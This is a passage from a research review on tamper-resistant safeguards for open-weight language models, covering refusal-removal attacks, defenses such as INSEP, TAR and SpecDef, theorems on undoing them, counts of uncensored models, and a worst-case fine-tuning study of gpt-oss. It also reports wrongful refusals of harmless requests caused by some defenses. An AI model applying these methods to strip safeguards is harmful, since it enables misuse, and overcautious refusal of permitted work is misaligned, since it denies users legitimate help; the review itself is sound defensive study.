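An attacker can calculate a new refusal direction from a defended model if its activations still differ clearly between harmful and harmless requests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to reduce this difference. They measure it as

d = (m_H − m_B)² / (v_H + v_B)

where m_H and m_B are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, and v_H and v_B are their variances. If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, d is 8. If training moves the averages to 4.2 and 3.8, d falls to 0.08. Shrinking every activation would not help, because halving them all divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by four. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its helpful answers, so refusal has to depend on something that the edit does not remove.

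The team compared INSEP with six earlier defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked the models with four kinds of weight edit and a scripted opening. Their composite score multiplies three numbers: one minus the average harm, the lowest of three measures of response quality, and the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

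| Defense | Harm, standard edit | Harm, automated search for an edit | Harm, scripted opening | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

ReFAT barely reduced the harm from the standard edit and left the model much more vulnerable to a scripted opening. ReFAT's composite score was lower than the undefended model's on five of the eight models, and ART's was lower on two.

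Qwen2.5-7B protected with AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal, had very low harm scores, but only about half of its responses were coherent and answered the question. Truong (2026) introduced AMRA in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* and reported modest benefits. AMRA raised refusal after the edit by about 2 points on Llama-3-8B and 15 points on Gemma-2-9B, but the rate of harmful output on Gemma stayed about the same.

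The comparison favors INSEP in several ways. Brugere and colleagues trained it against scripted openings, which none of the other defenses covered. The requests used to prepare the edits also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The competing defenses ran with default settings, and a search for better settings raised the composite score for circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.76, much closer to INSEP's. Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, so INSEP might still fail against it.

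Ordinary safety training has not solved the problem either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer model releases and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

### Unreliable answers and missing knowledge

Russinovich accepts that attackers will remove refusals and tries to make the resulting answers untrustworthy. His defense simulates an edit during training and teaches the edited model to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. Separate loss terms keep the released model's normal behavior close to the original's.

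He first tested the idea by training Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase. When he trained it under the simulated edit, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies before a real edit and 99.98% afterward. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% before and 0.14% afterward. A defender can therefore teach a model a behavior that stays almost entirely hidden until someone removes its refusals.

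The full defense met its targets on seven of eight models. After an attack, a language-model judge found fatal errors in 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. But an attacker who combined 64 answers from Qwen3-14B recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models. The defense also fails if an undefended copy of the model is public, so it cannot protect models already released. Russinovich adds that safe deployment would require closer control over the false answers.

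Kuo and colleagues argue that robust protection requires removing the harmful knowledge itself, so that an edit has nothing to expose. They did not test this on a model trained on filtered data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that such a model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Removing knowledge would also do little about some of the harms in BeaverTails, such as abusive language.

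## Measured side effects: internal changes and the cost to legitimate users

An attack success rate shows whether a safeguard resisted attacks, but not how it changed the model. The safeguard may have erased the dangerous knowledge, blocked the usual ways of reaching it, or made the model worse at everything. Which of these happened affects how well the safeguard will resist new attacks and how useful the model remains to legitimate users.

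### Looking inside a protected model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. If it can separate harmful from harmless text using only the activations at one layer, that layer still contains information that distinguishes them. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a larger classifier might succeed.

RepNoise changed weights throughout the model, but a probe could still detect harmful text almost as well as before. This alone does not show that the model kept its harmful abilities, because detecting harmful text takes much less information than writing it. Fine-tuning on harmless data largely restored those abilities, which is better evidence that the model had kept them.

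In failed attacks on TAR, the loss spiked early in training. Qi and colleagues attributed the spike to huge gradients that changed the weights too much. But the attacks used AdamW, an optimizer whose step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Steps of ordinary size may therefore have done the damage because the loss is so steep around the released weights. A gentler start avoided the spike, so the obstacle lay only at the beginning of training.

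PATCHER's inventors tracked the loss on safe answers during each simulated attack. As the defense training progressed, attacks raised this loss more and more slowly, and eventually more slowly than in a model with plain safety training. The loss on harmful answers also stayed higher, although PATCHER's training never targets it directly. When the attacker used preference training instead, the probability of safe answers dropped sharply after about 500 steps. The inventors infer that preference training moves the weights in a different direction from the fine-tuning they had simulated. PATCHER therefore seems to protect the model only against weight changes in certain directions.

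Kuo and colleagues compared activations directly. They removed the refusal direction from an undefended model, a SEAM model and a TAR model, then had each generate 128 tokens in reply to harmful and harmless prompts. They plotted the activations at the last token in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in the TAR model, followed by SEAM and then the undefended model. TAR also best resisted the removal of its refusal direction, and the undefended model resisted it least, so they suggest that a model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts helps it refuse.

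The plots are weak evidence for that explanation. After 128 tokens, the activations reflect what the model has just written, and a refusal looks different from a helpful answer, so a model that refuses more harmful prompts would show a wider gap for that reason alone. In a related plot of the undefended model, several harmful prompts moved toward the harmless group but the model still refused them, so separation cannot be the whole explanation. Kuo and colleagues judged the gaps by eye and did not train probes, which would have given a number to compare.

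### Gone, hidden or hard to reach

If a safeguard has removed knowledge from the model, an attacker has to teach it again, and training on unrelated text should not bring it back. If the knowledge is still there but hidden, a different prompt or a small edit to the model may reveal it. If the knowledge is only hard to recover by gradient descent, a more stable training run should recover it.

TAR's biology models show signs of the last two. Much of the first model's hidden knowledge reappeared in Llama's chat format, and smoother training recovered the corrected model's score. Neither result suggests that TAR erased the knowledge.

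Researchers who study image classifiers call the third case gradient masking. Attackers use gradients to find small changes to a picture that make the classifier mislabel it. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack stalls. But pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can look for them by leaving the rounding out when computing the gradient. Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on gradient masking by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner among the work showing that robustness to one fixed attack often disappears when the attacker changes the attack slightly.

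Defenses against fine-tuning can make gradients unusable by making them too large or too small. TAR's gradients are too large at the start of training. Zloczower and colleagues describe a possible mechanism for the opposite case, in which the released model starts in a nearly flat region of the harmful loss and training makes little progress until it reaches a steeper region. They do not claim that every such defense works this way.

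Gradient masking should protect a model against fine-tuning even less than it protects an image classifier against adversarial images. Fine-tuning changes the weights at every step, so it can move the model out of the region where the gradients are unusable. Someone attacking an image classifier doesn't change its weights and has to work around the same masked gradients throughout the attack.

One warning sign of masking is that a defense works better against attacks that use gradients than against attacks that don't. In one of Kuo and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 50.4%, but reduced the success rate of a weight edit, which doesn't use gradients, only from 99% to 83%. This is consistent with TAR mainly interfering with training, but it is not conclusive, because only 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the weight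 edit was the stronger attack even without the defense.

### Losses in general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, measured general ability mainly with MMLU, leaving out the subjects closest to the knowledge they had removed. Accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points for the biology version, 11.7 for chemistry and 7.5 for cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the two released biology models.

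| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (competition math) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
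| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The corrected model lost about a sixth of its MMLU score but almost all of its ability to solve school math problems. MMLU requires only the letter of an answer, while a math problem takes several sentences of connected reasoning, and the TAR models often produced nonsense in answers that long. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage. The last two rows show that training the model to forget biology also weakened its refusals on other subjects, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of the earlier training.

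Less resistant safeguards reduce general capabilities much less. The unlearning methods LLMU and RMU lowered the biology version's MMLU score by less than two points, but WMDP scores returned to 61% and 65% on average after attacks. Similarly, among refusal safeguards, circuit breakers barely changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score, while TAR lowered it from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time against circuit breakers and 63.9% against TAR.

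Kuo and colleagues measured the effect on everyday requests, using instructions from Alpaca. They counted wrongful refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases. They also computed ROUGE-L, which scores an answer from 0 to 100 by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer.

| Llama model size | Wrongful refusals, undefended | Wrongful refusals, SEAM | Wrongful refusals, TAR | ROUGE-L, undefended | ROUGE-L, SEAM | ROUGE-L, TAR |
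|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 29.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| 3 billion | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 31.0 | 30.2 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 31.6 | 31.3 | 28.9 |

SEAM barely changed the wording of answers, but an 8-billion-parameter model defended with it refused about 2.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for the undefended model. TAR did more damage to the smaller models. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model refused 13.5% of harmless requests with TAR, 3% with SEAM and none without a defense. These figures probably understate TAR's usual side effects, because Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps to keep wrongful refusals down, while the original method used 64.

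ROUGE-L also misses some of the harm because it measures similarity of wording rather than correctness. On the 8-billion-parameter model, TAR's MMLU score fell by 20.6 points while its ROUGE-L score fell by 2.7. SEAM's MMLU score fell by five points.

Making Zephyr resistant with VAA also reduced its ability, so the model started with a score of 0.425 instead of 0.664. If guessing earns about 0.25 on these tests, the model kept only about 42% of its score above chance. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings by weighing safety against ability on a validation set, so careless tuning was probably not the only cause of the loss.

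### Whether users can still adapt the model

A model can pass all these tests at release and still be hard to fine-tune, which the optional trainability criterion is meant to detect. The SEAM, CTRAP and SDD papers report little or no loss of performance after ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as school math and classifying reviews.

The attacks used to test PATCHER mixed math problems with harmful examples, so useful and harmful learning could be measured in the same runs. The table gives the results for rank-32 LoRA, with the attack success rate averaged over three sets of requests.

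| Defense | Math, rate 10⁻⁵ | Attack success, rate 10⁻⁵ | Math, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Attack success, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 16.0% | 1.3% | 9.0% | 67.5% |
| Vaccine | 29.1% | 16.5% | 22.1% | 78.7% |
| Booster | 8.0% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 62.7% |
| PATCHER | 16.6% | 0.7% | 19.1% | 61.0% |

At the lower rate, the Vaccine model learned the most math and became the most harmful, while the Booster model learned the least math and became the least harmful. A defense that slows all learning would produce this pattern. At the higher rate, Booster still prevented most of the math learning but no longer prevented most of the harm, the worst combination for a developer. The original Booster paper reported that the defense preserved performance on the customer's task, so its effect may depend on the model and settings.

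PATCHER did better than plain safety training in both respects at both rates. With full-parameter fine-tuning, its math accuracy was 29.6%, well above its LoRA results. The PATCHER paper suggests that a model trained to withstand changes to its weights may respond too little to small LoRA updates. But plain safety training did no better with LoRA, so PATCHER is unlikely to be the main cause.

They also replaced the math problems with Alpaca's general instructions and tested the models on MMLU and on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a length limit. PATCHER scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for plain safety training and 27.7% for TAR. TAR scored highest on IFEval, at 20.7% to PATCHER's 13.7%, so TAR could still learn to follow instructions even though its MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Booster scored only 14.6% on MMLU,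 which suggests that the model failed to give answers in the expected form.

The more serious concern with TAR's biology model is that harmless training may undo its safeguard, as the earlier test with TAR's retain set suggests. A company that trains the model on general documents could remove the safeguard without noticing.

Condition-number immunization is designed to keep one task, chosen by the defender, easy to learn, but ResNet18 still lost up to six points of accuracy on that task. Users who adapt the model to a different task have no guarantee that it will be easy to learn. SpecDef slows all training, whatever the task.

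### Why biology makes the trade-off hard

Vaccine developers and bioweapon developers both need to know how viruses infect cells, how immune systems respond and what the technical terms mean. Training a model on either subject therefore changes many of the same internal features.

The overlap can be expressed as the cosine c between the harmful and benign gradients. Suppose a defender could block all movement along the harmful gradient and leave every other direction free. For a small step, the share of benign progress that survives is

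1 − c²

A legitimate user keeps 99% of the progress per step if c is 0.1, but only 19% if c is 0.9. The same problem arises in real defenses whenever the two tasks rely on the same features, even though these defenses do not block exactly one direction. The problem is harder for SEAM because it is designed to make gradients oppose each other even where the subjects overlap.

TAR's two biology models come close to a natural experiment, because the first model's retain data included biology text by mistake and the second's did not. Qi and colleagues gave both models 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a value of 16 means the same uncertainty as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended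 model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

Preserving biology knowledge apparently kept the first model fluent on the subject, but also left more of the dangerous knowledge easy to access. Perplexity measures fluency, not accuracy, so the first model's low perplexity does not mean its answers were correct.

Cleaner data can reduce the overlap if the defender can separate dangerous papers from ordinary ones. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter lowered the MMLU score by only 0.1 points. But sorting doesn't help when vaccine developers and weapon makers need the same fact.

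### The defender's computing bill

PATCHER's inventors timed several defenses on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Defense | Hours | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 1.00 | 35 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 36 GB |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 GB |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 GB |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 GB |

TAR's time covers only 250 outer updates, while plain safety training made 15,000 updates in an hour, so each TAR update took about 150 times as long. Tamirisa and colleagues used 750 outer updates for each area of knowledge, which would take 7.5 hours on the small model at this speed. Running PATCHER's attack and defense in parallel was faster but raised total memory use to 91 GB across the GPUs.

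These times leave out the search for good settings. The PATCHER paper reports trying 16 combinations for Booster and eight values for Vaccine. If every trial ran to the end, Booster's search would take 53 hours and Vaccine's about 11. The paper adds that Vaccine, Booster and TAR need careful retuning for each model size to keep training stable, so a developer with a family of models would have to repeat the search several times. That is still very little computing compared with pretraining. For a developer deciding whether to use TAR, the model's loss of nearly all its school math ability is a much stronger objection than the computing time.

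## Proofs and arguments about what is possible

Almost certainly, no tamper-resistant safeguard can stop everyone who holds a model's weights, because someone with enough money can discard them and train a model from scratch. It doesn't follow that no safeguard can make tampering expensive enough to matter. Whether one can depends on who the attackers are, what they can spend and what alternatives they have.

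### The ceiling on protection

Suppose an attacker wants a particular harmful ability. Let U be the cost of getting it by tampering with an undefended model, D the cost of tampering with the defended version, and A the cost of the cheapest route that doesn't use this model at all. The attacker takes the cheaper option, so the defense adds

min(D, A) − min(U, A)

to the attacker's cost. If U is less than A, this can never exceed A − U, however large D becomes. If A is no greater than U, the defense adds nothing.

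For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the earlier cost estimates, U is about $100. If the only alternative is to pretrain a similar model, A is about $1.5 million in computing (500,000 accelerator-hours at $3 each), so a perfect defense could add almost that much to an attacker's cost. If another open model has the same ability and its refusals also cost $100 to remove, a perfect defense adds nothing.

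The ceiling therefore depends on what other developers have released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model adds little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They recommend the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter measures for those well behind. Tamper resistance should likewise be worth most in a model that is ahead of every other open model. O'Brien and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which describes model weights as "prohibitively expensive for most actors to develop independently". This expense keeps A high only until someone releases a comparable model without an effective safeguard.

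If ten developers release equally capable models and only nine protect theirs, the nine safeguards do little to prevent misuse because attackers can use the tenth model. Each of the nine developers could argue that its own safeguard is therefore pointless, but if they all dropped their safeguards, their models would remain unprotected even after the tenth developer protected its own. Tse and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which successive releases each add an acceptable amount of risk but the total becomes substantial.

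### Limits on controlling curvature

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues proved two theorems about defenses, such as SpecDef, that slow training by raising the curvature of the loss. Both apply to networks that alternate weight matrices with activation functions, which are fixed functions applied to each number between layers. The theorems assume that the input data has a limited size and that the activation functions and their first and second derivatives do not greatly magnify changes in their inputs.

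Under these assumptions, a defender who wants to preserve the model's outputs can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. Each block of the Hessian is a product of factors from the data, the activation functions and the weights, and only the weights are unbounded. If the data contributes at most c and everything else at most K, no choice of data can raise the curvature from that block above cK. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to modern language models and that any exception would need a very exotic architecture.

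The second theorem gives the cost of undoing such a defense. If M is the largest singular value among a network's n weight matrices, an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers

which are layers without activation functions. In a 32-layer network with M at 1,000,000, setting k to 3 brings the largest singular value down to 100 with at most 64 added layers. If all the layers are the same size, the model becomes three times as large. The table shows how the cost of reaching 100 grows as the defender raises M (arithmetic).

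| Largest singular value set by the defender | k | Added layers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 64 |
| 100,000,000 | 4 | 96 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 5 | 128 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 6 | 160 |

Each time the defender makes M a hundred times larger, the attacker needs only 32 more layers. The theorem gives an upper limit on what the attacker needs, so it doesn't guarantee even this much protection. Rosati and colleagues think that more efficient general attacks are unlikely, but acknowledge that SpecDef itself is easier to undo because it doesn't hide its changes.

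Lower singular values do not guarantee that training will succeed, so the team also tested whether it does. They first defended a single layer of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B. With a multiplier of one million, relearning failed until they added two layers. It then took 100 steps, compared with 80 for the undefended model. With a multiplier of one billion, adding three layers was enough for relearning to succeed.

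Undoing the defense took more resources when it covered a whole model. The team applied SpecDef to every layer of a small chat model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Restoring normal training then required enlarging the defended model about fourfold for a multiplier of 100,000, sixfold for one million and tenfold for ten million. The team reports that memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

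If the same ratios held for an 8-billion-parameter model, the model in the sixfold case would have about 117 billion parameters. That is too large for a consumer GPU, but by the 6 × N × D formula, a $100 attack would still cost only about $1,500. Defending every layer would also leave legitimate users with a model more than twice its original size. The defender could avoid this by protecting fewer layers, but the defense would then be cheaper to undo.

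### Defenses outside the theorems

Rosati and colleagues write in their main text that the result applies to any method that slows harmful training, but their appendix supports a narrower conclusion. In models defended with TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods, they found that the singular values closely matched those of the original model and that none exceeded about 15. These defenses do not work by raising the largest singular values, and they acknowledge there that the theory does not rule out such defenses as a class.

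The evidence against these safeguards is experimental. The team suspected that they work by leaving the harmful loss unusually flat in certain directions, so it mildly changed each model's curvature while preserving its outputs. At the low learning rate where RepNoise, RMU and NPO had resisted 510 steps of training, the changed models scored above 60% on WMDP biology questions after an average of 26, 23 and 73 steps, respectively. TAR was more resistant. Its average final score was 51%, and the model broke down in at least one run.

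The theorems also don't cover self-destruction defenses that let harmful training proceed at normal speed and rely on it to ruin the model's other abilities. They don't cover models that never learned the dangerous material either, because an attacker has to supply that knowledge as well as train efficiently.

### Whether missing knowledge guarantees resistance

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues proved that a developer cannot establish tamper resistance just by showing that a model contains no information about a harmful task. Zero mutual information at release does not by itself guarantee that recovering the harmful capability takes more than one training step.

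Their counterexample has one weight, a. The input X is either −1 or 1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

½(a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. If the output is abX instead and the developer releases the model with both a and b at 0, both gradients are zero and ordinary training never starts. The two models contain equally little information, but one recovers immediately and the other never does.

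The team also retrained O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. It then repeated the attack after rescaling some weights to change how fast the models learned without changing their outputs. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
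| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling alone made the unfiltered model about as resistant as the filtered one, so slow relearning is poor evidence that knowledge is missing. The held-out results do not establish the stronger suggestion in the paper's introduction that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. The faster filtered model matched the unfiltered one on questions it had trained on but remained six points behind on new ones, although three runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from that gap. Also, only the filtered model in this comparison was tuned for speed. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as a limit on what developers can certify rather than on the usefulness of filtering.

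The proof counts training steps but not the work of finding data. In the counterexample, the model lacks a single fact, which any one training example supplies. Someone restoring thousands of facts about pathogens would still need suitable data, which rescaling the weights cannot provide, so filtering could make the task harder in a way this proof does not address.

### The attacker's choice of budget

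Zloczower and colleagues warn about current defenses because the attacker sets the training budget after the defender has committed to the weights. Because of this asymmetry, one successful test does not establish lasting protection, but the asymmetry does not prove that lasting protection is impossible. A proof would have to show that every defended model becomes both harmful and capable at some budget smaller than the attacker's alternatives would require. Zloczower and colleagues do not claim to have shown this, and one defense, VAA, kept harmfulness low in all their attacks on Zephyr.

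In encryption, the defender commits first and can still win. The designer of a cipher publishes the method, and attackers decide later how much computing power to use. But each extra bit in the secret key doubles the number of possible keys, so 40 extra bits multiply the work of trying them all by about a trillion. Curvature control favors the attacker instead, because the defender has to multiply M by 100 to make the attacker add another 32 layers. A durable safeguard needs the attacker's work to grow much faster than the defender's, and nobody has shown that any trained safeguard achieves this.

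### The case for partial protection

A safeguard that fails against experts may still stop other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but it still describes highly motivated attackers as a concern. Tse and colleagues list four kinds of attacker, the first two being ordinary users with ready-made tools and skilled developers with a single machine. A defense that only custom training code can defeat might stop most attackers of these two kinds.

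Tse and colleagues also give the main objection to this argument, which is that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If removing a safeguard costs $30,000 and 10,000 people download the altered model, the cost is $3 per person. The safeguards therefore deter unskilled users only until someone publishes an altered copy. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk is already concentrated among well-resourced actors, who are the hardest to deter.

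Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability has some value if other people use the time to prepare. Tse and colleagues list measures that could make society more resilient, including better cybersecurity and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Some of these might take effect in time if a safeguard lasted a year, but not if it lasted only a week, as Mazeika says Llama 2's refusals did.

The case for using safeguards to prevent accidents is stronger. The arguments above about determined attackers do not apply to a company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations, because it is not looking for harmful abilities and so has no reason to switch to another model, buy more computing power or download an altered copy. As Qi and colleagues argue, a safeguard can prevent accidents even if a determined attacker could remove it. Rosati and colleagues think resistance to training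 could also help prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns unsafe behavior because its training happens to reward it. The safeguard must still let the company's own training succeed, which rules out SpecDef in its present form.

### Encryption and hardware

Some researchers propose protecting the weights with cryptography or special hardware rather than training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's parameters and might allow only authorized users with a key to modify them. It describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding. Encryption alone is not enough, because a computer normally needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and a user who controls that computer could copy them and train the copy.

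Rosati and colleagues suggest three other directions for research but do not develop them:

- Hardware attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running. A developer could release the decryption key only to chips running an approved program that keeps the weights hidden. Users would need compatible hardware and would have to trust whoever approves the software. If one owner managed to extract the weights from a chip, that person could publish them for everyone.
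- Functional encryption lets someone compute a chosen function of encrypted data without seeing the data itself. In principle, users could obtain a model's answers without ever holding readable weights, but known general-purpose schemes are far too slow for models with billions of parameters.
- Model compilation would presumably turn the model into a program that runs normally but is hard to take apart, much as companies sell software without its source code. Its protection would depend on how hard it was to reconstruct the weights from the program.

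All of these approaches give up part of what makes open weights useful. People could still run a protected model on their own premises and keep their data private. But outside researchers could no longer freely inspect its internal workings, and a group that wanted to adapt it to a neglected language would need the developer's permission. The model would also not count as open-weight under the usual definition, which requires that people can download the weights in readable form.

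Protection would still have a limit even if the weights were hidden, because an attacker could train another model on the protected model's answers or use a different open model with weaker safeguards. Rosati and colleagues do not analyze the first of these risks.

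## Observations of released models, developer practice and regulation

One objection to tamper-resistant safeguards is that a single skilled team can remove them and share the result. This already happens with ordinary refusals. Public websites offer thousands of models without working refusals, so someone who wants such a model does not need to fine-tune one.

### Modified models in circulation

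10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), searched Hugging Face for models deliberately altered to refuse less, through fine-tuning, weight edits or related methods. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 such models, plus 8,164 compressed copies in formats that run on ordinary computers.

At least 1,055 accounts had published altered models, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it hosted, but 10a Labs reports that further copies remain elsewhere.

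After a free program that reduced the work to a single command came into use in November 2025, the average number of new originals rose from 89 a month to 338. The program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which would leave about 155 a month made in other ways. That is more than the earlier average of 89, so the program may not explain the whole increase. However, its true share could be higher, because 21% of all the originals carry no sign of the method used.

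*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. The number of new altered models per month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Both studies found rapid growth, but their totals are not directly comparable because they used different search methods and periods.

Those 11,598 altered models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A typical one probably has far fewer than the average, because a few popular models account for much of the total. The tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least 14%. Downloads are even more uneven across Hugging Face as a whole. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads.

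### What the counts cannot show

Download counts can overstate or understate the number of users, because one person or automated system may download the same file many times, and a single copy may serve thousands of people. The counts also don't measure what people do with a model. Some people want a model that doesn't refuse requests so that they can write fiction or test their own computer security.

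10a Labs classified 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models, based on evidence of their purpose. It found 411 (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning that their authors had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest ambiguous. All the projects together had about 11,600 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The average was seven stars each, so most of the projects probably reached few people. Publishing a malicious tool also does not show that it worked or that anyone used it.

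The counts are uncertain because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the Hugging Face search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgments. The search also left out private copies and other model-sharing sites, so the true number of altered models could be much higher.

Altered models are not necessarily dangerous. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, and a model that complies may still give poor answers. About 41% of the repositories 10a Labs found hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are easy to run at home but much less capable than the best open models.

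These studies concern refusals rather than removed knowledge. 10a Labs did not compare models with and without tamper-resistant safeguards, so its results cannot show whether such a safeguard would have slowed anyone down.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or cause harm, and that it could not add protections or revoke access after release. It therefore investigated beforehand whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

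"High" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the attacker's role using OpenAI's own training system. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 GPU hours, which would cost about $6.3 million at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. That is close to the top of the attacker's budget range, so for the richest attackers the main obstacle to training their own model would be expertise and data rather than the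 price of the final training run.

The team first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behavior, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

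| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

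The released model scored zero on the questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had created training data for that skill. In four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

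Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity achieved little. The team used 264 hacking exercises, in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. No model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches.

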